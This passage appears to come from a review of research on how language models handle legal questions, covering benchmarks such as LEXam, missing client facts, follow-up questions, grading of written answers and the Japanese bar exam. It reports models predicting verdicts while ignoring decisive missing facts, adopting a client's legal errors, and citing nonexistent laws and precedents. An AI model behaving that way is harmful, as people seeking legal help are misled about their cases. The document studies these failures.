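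The realistic stories change the problem as well as its presentation, so a different choice may be a sensible response to different circumstances. Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on whether models regard any of the choices as having real consequences, and they warn that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision. The result suggests testing whether a model answering legal questions brings in duties and facts that the prompt doesn't mention, and whether it does so more often when advising a client than when answering an examiner.

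### What people leave out when they describe their own case

Many people with legal problems have no lawyer to turn their story into a clear question. About three quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed each year in US state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to figures cited by Lou and Shin (2026) in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. They argue that legal benchmarks measure how models perform in the best case, because an expert has already selected and arranged the facts.

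Lou and Shin tested three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini) on 100 four-option questions in English from LEXam, to which they added typos or irrelevant sentences. In one test, they inserted a typo every two, three or four words by deleting a letter, swapping two letters or replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. In another, they placed 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it. In a third, they scattered such sentences between the parts of the question and between the options.

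Accuracy generally fell with both typos and irrelevant text, but more typos didn't always lower the score, and the models' ranking changed. With only 100 questions, a single score has a margin of error of up to about ten points, so much of these irregularities could be due to chance. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a starting point for discussion.

The changes also don't fully match how people write. Few clients make a typo in every second word, and some typos can obscure the question. Lou and Shin's sample question asks the candidate to select the statements that do *not* apply, and the altered version misspells "not". The tests with scenery also removed all line breaks, which alone may have made the questions harder. A client's irrelevant details are more likely to concern the dispute, as Priya's need for rent money does. Lou and Shin expect such details to distract a model more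 than scenery would.

Missing facts are probably a bigger problem than misspelled ones, because a reader can correct a typo but can't reconstruct a fact the writer left out. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often people leave out the facts that decide a case. They recruited 16 undergraduates in China, half of them studying law, and used 50 real civil judgments. In each case, legal experts had identified two details that the outcome depended on. The students read each plaintiff's claims and facts for two minutes, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff, asking whether the claims would succeed.

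The law students included 86.6% of the key details that the outcome depended on, compared with 68.1% for the students without legal training, although their messages were of similar length. The law students mentioned both key details in 79% of their messages, compared with 56% for the other students.

These figures may not match what real clients do. Priya knows her own case far better than a student who read about it for two minutes, so she may forget less. She also has reasons to leave things out that the students didn't have, such as embarrassment about the burn. Each group also had only eight students. But the law students read the same material for the same two minutes, so their advantage probably comes from knowing which facts matter, which most clients don't know.

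### Answering without the missing fact

Zhang and colleagues next gave the incomplete messages to three models. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, sorted the replies into four types.

| Type of reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that important facts are missing | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| General advice that covers the different possibilities | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| General advice that ignores the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
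| Predicts the verdict anyway | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

In one message, a farmer complains that a neighbour called Chen took 500 bundles of cornstalks, worth 9 yuan each. The police had mediated an earlier quarrel between the two about a sheep, and both had signed a document, but the farmer doesn't say what was in it. If the document gave Chen the cornstalks, the claim may well fail. Kimi-K2.5 told the farmer that suing for the full 4,500 yuan was "absolutely" possible and recommended going to the local court.

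A student who read this story in an exam could reasonably assume that the document didn't matter, because an examiner would have stated any term that mattered. The model seems to have treated the message the same way, even though its writer didn't know what mattered.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the models rarely pointed out that facts were missing. Counting only those replies makes the models look worse than they were, because advice that covers the different possibilities can be just as useful. A lawyer might tell the farmer, "If you agreed to give her the cornstalks, you can't claim for them, but if you didn't, you probably can." GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 did one or the other in about 40% of their replies and Kimi-K2.5 in about 32%, so each model still ignored the missing facts in most of its replies.

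Afane, Robitschek and colleagues (2026) describe the same tendency in *Learning When Not to Decide*. They call it presumptuousness and consider it especially serious in law, where deciding whether the evidence is sufficient is a core part of the job. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models in consultations that run over several messages, adds that a model may adopt a client's mistake about the law and present it as a professional conclusion. In Priya's case, a model could accept that the burn "was there before" and base its whole answer on that.

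*InsufficiencyBench* tests for the problem in US law. It starts from 58 legal queries and adds 144 versions that lack a material fact, covering six areas of law and 24 jurisdictions. The model has to notice that something is missing, identify it and avoid a premature conclusion. Researchers can compare responses to the complete and incomplete versions of a query to check that a model asks for more information only when it needs to. Without this comparison, a model that never answered could score full marks for caution.

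### Disclaimers, refusals and useful questions

A model can respond to a legal question in several ways without giving a definite answer. In August 2023, Cheong, Xia and colleagues showed 20 legal experts realistic questions from the public and discussed seven kinds of reply with them (*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, 2024). These ranged from a content warning or a refusal, through neutral information and help with thinking the question through, to a recommended course of action. At the time, OpenAI's GPT models tended to refuse to give detailed advice.

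The experts generally preferred replies that gave information over ones that reached a legal judgment. Several suggested that a model should ask follow-up questions to draw out the relevant facts, because lawyers don't simply accept a client's first account. They also wanted the model to consider where the person lives, since the analysis of a lease, for example, varies by location.

Developers have a legal reason to be careful, because US states prohibit unlicensed people from giving legal advice. California, for instance, lets paralegals gather facts and retrieve information but not advise. Cheong and colleagues explain that scholars disagree about how these rules apply to AI systems. The line between information and advice is also hard to draw. Telling Priya that her state has a 30-day deadline is information, but she can turn it into advice by working out the date on a calendar.

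There is little evidence on how often current models add disclaimers to legal answers or refuse to give them. Even a reliable count would need careful interpretation, because some disclaimers are generic and others are specific to the case. "I am not a lawyer" is equally true for every question, so a model could add it to every reply without identifying a missing fact, and the user would learn nothing about their own case. A specific disclaimer such as "This depends on your state's deadline" shows the user what to look up.

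Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, which used newer models, showed that follow-up questions can help. They built two versions of a consultation from each of 432 Chinese civil judgments, one complete and one without the facts that decided the case. The models then predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The score is again a kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement with the court. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" lowers the score more than an error of one category.

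| Model | Incomplete account | After asking its own questions | Complete account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

Each row covers the same cases and verdicts, so the gap between results with incomplete and complete accounts is good evidence that giving models a complete account, as exams do, makes a large difference. Claude Opus 5 closed about 40% of that gap by asking questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash about 30% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 26%.

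The models may do worse with real clients. Another model played the client and had instructions to answer relevant questions from the facts of the case, whereas a person may misunderstand the question or not know the answer. The consultations are also synthetic and concern only Chinese civil law. Even when the models had all the facts, their agreement with the courts was far from perfect, so missing facts are only part of the difficulty.

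The models' scores depended on which questions they asked. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues compared dialogues in which the model's questions had brought out the decisive facts with dialogues in which they had not. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 after useful questions but only 0.386 after unhelpful ones, which is lower than the 0.431 it scored without asking anything. The other two models showed the same pattern. The irrelevant answers may have distracted the models, or the models may have treated the account as complete once they had asked about it. In the deposit dispute, a model that asks Priya why she moved out may seem as diligent as one that asks when the landlord sent his letter, but it needs the date of the letter to work out whether he missed the deadline.

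## Legal answers written out in full

If the lawnmower question asked for a written answer instead of offering four options, candidates couldn't pick C just because it sounds like good law. They would have to notice that the dispute depends on timing, state when an acceptance and a withdrawal take effect, and point out that nine o'clock comes before noon. An examiner could see that a candidate who wrote "yes, because they had agreed on a price" had reached the right result but missed the issue.

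### Finding the issue without a hint

In *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam*, Barros, Moore and Barros-King gave GPT-4 a property law exam from Stetson University in August 2024. In one question, Beth sells her land to Carl, and the deed reserves a right for Abe, a neighbour, to drive across the land. In most US states a seller can't reserve such a right for a third person, so Abe's right is probably invalid.

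When asked for the legal issues, GPT-4 listed general points about rights of way and never mentioned this rule. When asked whether Abe's right was valid, it missed the rule again and answered that the right appeared to be valid. When the last prompt named the rule, GPT-4 stated it correctly and noted that the deed would normally break it. But it concluded that Abe's right was valid because he owned the land next door, an exception that does not exist.

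These answers show that GPT-4 had learned the rule but didn't raise it without a hint, and misapplied it after getting one. A wrong multiple-choice answer would not have shown this. Multiple-choice options can also supply the hint, since an option such as "No, because a seller cannot reserve a right for a third person" names the issue. Barros and colleagues argue that hints in the bar exam's multiple-choice questions help explain why GPT-4 did much better on those questions than on the essays. They also found that GPT-4 was weaker on less common issues, including some that property courses routinely teach.

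The study is small, with one essay exam and 98 multiple-choice questions, and its results are out of date. In August 2025 the same team gave GPT-5 the question about Abe. GPT-5 found the rule without help and added that many modern courts reject it.

### What a written explanation can show

In its last answer about Abe, GPT-4 may have applied the rule step by step and gone wrong at the exception. Or it may have favoured "valid" from the start, as in its previous answer, and produced an exception to support that result. Barros and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4 had made up a rule or misapplied the real one, and reading the answer more closely wouldn't settle the question.

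Even when an answer is correct, the written explanation may not show how the model reached it. If the model gives the letter first and explains it afterwards, the explanation can't have produced the letter. If the explanation comes first, the model still has the question to work from, so the explanation may have made little difference. A model that has memorized C as the answer to the lawnmower question could still explain the mailbox rule correctly.

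A researcher could test this by editing the explanation. Suppose a model has written that the neighbour posted her letter at nine. The researcher changes "nine" to "two in the afternoon" in the model's text, leaves the question alone, and lets the model finish. If it still concludes that there is a contract, that conclusion probably didn't depend on the edited sentence. But the model may have detected the conflict with the question and disregarded the edit, so one such result proves little.

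A written argument is useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A judge may form a view of a case before writing the opinion, and the parties can still check whether the reasons support the result. An examiner can check a model's essay in the same way. A good essay shows that the model can produce a sound legal argument, but it is weaker evidence that the model used that argument to reach its answer.

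### How LEXam grades written answers

LEXam's 2,841 open questions come from the same 340 Zurich exams as its multiple-choice items. Professors in 116 courses set the exams between 2016 and 2023. The questions average 174 words, and the professors' reference answers average 247.

In one sample question, A and B live in Switzerland and C lives in France. Their contract sends disputes either to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts, and B wants to start arbitration against A. The question is whether the Swiss Private International Law Act determines if the arbitration clause is valid. The reference answer concludes that the Act doesn't apply, because article 176 requires an arbitral seat in Switzerland and at least one party from abroad, and A and B both live in Switzerland. The model's answer scored 0.2 out of 1. It relied on article 193, never discussed where the parties live,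 and explained which law governs the clause, which is a different question.

Three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B) grade each answer by comparing it with the reference, and the lowest score counts. Fan and colleagues chose this method partly because models tend to favour their own answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 82.2 out of 100 when GPT-4o grades alone, but 67.4 under this method.

To check the grading, three legally trained experts independently scored the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores differed by 1.95 points on average. Fan and colleagues then left out each expert in turn and compared that expert's scores and the model graders' scores with the average of the other two experts. The models came closer than the expert on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. These counts overstate how well the models grade, because a grader who gave every answer 3 out of 10 without reading it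 would have come closer than the expert about half the time.

Wide disagreement between graders is normal in law. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews research on legal grading and describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script. On average, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale.

A sound answer can lose marks when it differs from the single reference answer, because the grading prompt instructs the models to assume that the reference is complete and to penalise most points that it lacks. Nagl explains that German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible and well-argued solution as wrong. The law may also have changed since the exam. Since 2021, the test in article 176 has depended on the parties to the arbitration agreement instead of the parties to the proceedings, so C's home in France now counts. A model that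 applied the current rule would contradict the reference answer.

Model graders can also overlook errors serious enough to fail an exam. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model graded three model-written court judgments, using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the exam committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three judgments are too few to estimate how often this happens.

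### Written answers and multiple-choice scores compared

The table compares LEXam's written scores with accuracy on 1,660 four-option items. The newest written scores are for models released in 2025.

| Model | Written answers (out of 100) | Four-option items correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 55.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.9 | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.8 | 58.0% |
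| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 56.9 | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9 | 52.4% |
| o3-mini | 48.1 | 44.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.3 | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.3 | 28.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 27.3 | 47.1% |

The two columns use different scales. A written score of 70 means the answers matched roughly 70% of what the professors wanted, not that 70% of the answers were correct. GPT-5's higher score for written answers therefore doesn't show that they were easier for it.

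The order of the models is more informative. The top models rank similarly in both formats, but lower-ranked models can switch places. GPT-5 nano beats Gemma 3 12B by 17 points on the four-option items but trails it by 14 points on written answers. Gemma scores barely above chance on the four-option items but earns partial credit on written answers. GPT-5 nano may also have been hurt by the limit of 8,192 tokens for reasoning and answer combined, since a model that reasoned at length might have run out before it finished writing. Its written scores also varied more from question to question than those of most other models, which is consistent with some answers being cut short.

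Fan and colleagues tried to compare models with students on the open questions but decided the comparison would be unfair. Students write short answers under time pressure, and the model graders agreed less with experts when grading human answers.

Newer models do well on a similar test of Chinese law. *LexRubric* (2026) grades open-ended answers against lists of criteria, and Kimi K2.6 scored highest, with 75.21% of the available points. The paper's results suggest that models do particularly well on exam-style questions.

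### Expert grades on the Japanese bar exam

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) describes an experiment in which people graded every answer. The writing part of the Japanese bar exam contains long stories that raise several legal issues. In one, a trader agrees to buy five kilograms of matsutake mushrooms for 500,000 yen, and candidates must say whether the seller can claim the price.

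The researchers took 21 questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams, three in each of seven subjects. Three models answered each question three times, first with only the question, then with sample answers to other exam questions, and then with sample answers and the relevant statutes. Seven legal experts from a Japanese law faculty, one for each subject, graded the 189 answers. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

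| Model | Question alone | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 30.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 |

The overall average was 25.6. In the real exam, a score below 25 means automatic failure. The experts rated 162 of the answers "poor" and none "excellent".

The experts' comments on 104 of the answers help to explain why. Sample answers reduced the share of comments criticising the format, such as the use of bullet points instead of an argument, from 28% to 6%. Adding the statutes halved complaints about missing or incorrect law, from 34% to 17%. But complaints that a model had applied the law weakly to the facts hardly changed, at 36% for the question alone, 31% with sample answers and 28% with the statutes as well, so having the right law in the prompt didn't solve this problem. Each percentage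 is based on only about 35 comments, and commenting was optional.

A law graduate also checked every law and precedent that the models mentioned. Of 2,575 mentions of laws, 14.8% were false, meaning the law didn't exist or the model had misstated it. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 66.9% were false. When o3 had only the question, it made about 32 mentions of laws or precedents per answer, and 35% of them were false. GPT-4o made about five per answer, and 12% were false. Yet o3's average score was nearly twice GPT-4o's, so a higher score didn't mean more reliable citations.

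Some of the low scores may reflect strict grading. Choi and colleagues had no human answers graded alongside the models' answers, and with one expert per subject they couldn't measure how much graders would disagree. The average score was about 9 in civil law and 37 in constitutional law, and the difference could be due to the subjects or to the experts. o3, one of the models tested, earned grades from B to A+ when Maryland professors graded its answers alongside their students' answers. All three models are also old now.

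### Professors who preferred the models' answers

The most favourable evidence comes from contract law. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited sixteen professors from fourteen US law schools who teach from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions like those students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40 of them, ten each on cases or statutes, doctrines, hypothetical cases and policy.

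Each professor answered ten questions that a colleague had written. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook, each answered all 40. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, each time choosing the one they would rather give a student.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | NotebookLM | Professors |
|---|---|---|---|
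| Comparisons won, models against professors | 75.9% | 74.8% | 24.7% |
| Answers flagged as harmful to learning | 3.4% | 3.6% | 12.1% |

Every professor preferred the models' answers more often than not, although one did so in only 56% of comparisons. The answers each professor wrote won between 3% and 51% of comparisons with the models' answers, so the models were about as good as the best professor in the group.

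Language models write fluently, so the professors might have been rewarding style. Salinas and colleagues limited this effect by telling the models to write answers about as long as the professors'. They also measured seven features of each answer that a program can detect without understanding the law: length, structure, nuance, legal references, confidence of tone, readability and teaching devices such as questions. They then predicted how often the models would win from these features alone. The models won more often than predicted, and the gap was widest where the predicted chance of winning was lowest. Length was the only feature positively associated with winning to a statistically significant degree, and more readable answers tended to lose.

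The check makes it unlikely that these seven features explain the whole advantage. Other qualities, such as a smooth order of ideas, could still contribute, but the lower rate of harmful answers also suggests better content. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the professors, who aimed to spend no more than three minutes on an answer and were asked not to look anything up. Only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part.

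Gemini's win rate against professors was 74.2% on hypothetical cases and 77.2% on questions about a case or statute. Salinas and colleagues argue that a model can't answer a new hypothetical well just by retrieving a memorised answer. The win rates only partly support this, because they measure models relative to professors. If hypotheticals were harder for both, the models could do worse on them and still win as often.

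These results are compatible with the Japanese ones. An office-hours question is short and usually makes its topic clear, so the model rarely has to find the legal issue in a long description of facts. The professors also compared the models with busy colleagues, whereas the Japanese experts applied the standard of a professional exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro is newer than two of the three models in the Japanese study, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

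### Are essays harder to answer from memory?

Essay questions offer no options to recognise, and a blind guess earns almost nothing, but a model that has memorised the question may gain more from an essay than from a multiple-choice item, because reference answers are public too. Fan and colleagues downloaded the Zurich exams from a public website, and their dataset includes the professors' reference answers. A model that had memorised one of these answers could reproduce the issues, the provisions and the conclusion. LEXam's graders compare each answer with the same reference and give partial credit, so even a partly memorised outline would earn marks.

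Older exams have had more time to enter the training data, so higher scores on them may be a sign of recall. On LEXam, models' scores for written answers are lower on more recent exams, especially from 2019 onwards. Recall could explain this, but the mix of courses also changes from year to year, and Fan and colleagues suggest that the newer questions may be harder.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) applies the same check to the multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar exam. Without looking anything up, a model scored between 69 and 94 points out of 175 on the 2019 to 2023 exams, averaging 83.4, and 88 on the 2026 exam. These scores give no sign that it remembered the older exams. Running the check on the essay part would show whether published sample answers make a difference there.

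New questions are a better safeguard against recall. The contracts professors wrote their questions for the study, so the models can't have learned those exact questions and answers, although students ask similar ones every year. On questions answered in the casebook, NotebookLM, which had access to the book, won only 42% of its comparisons with Gemini, which didn't. This suggests that Gemini had already learned most of the law it needed.

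Changing a decisive fact would test essay answers in the same way as multiple-choice answers. If the gardener telephones before his neighbour posts her letter, a model repeating an essay it learned from the original story will still conclude that they have a contract. The grader can also see from the essay whether the model overlooked the change in timing or noticed it and applied the wrong rule.
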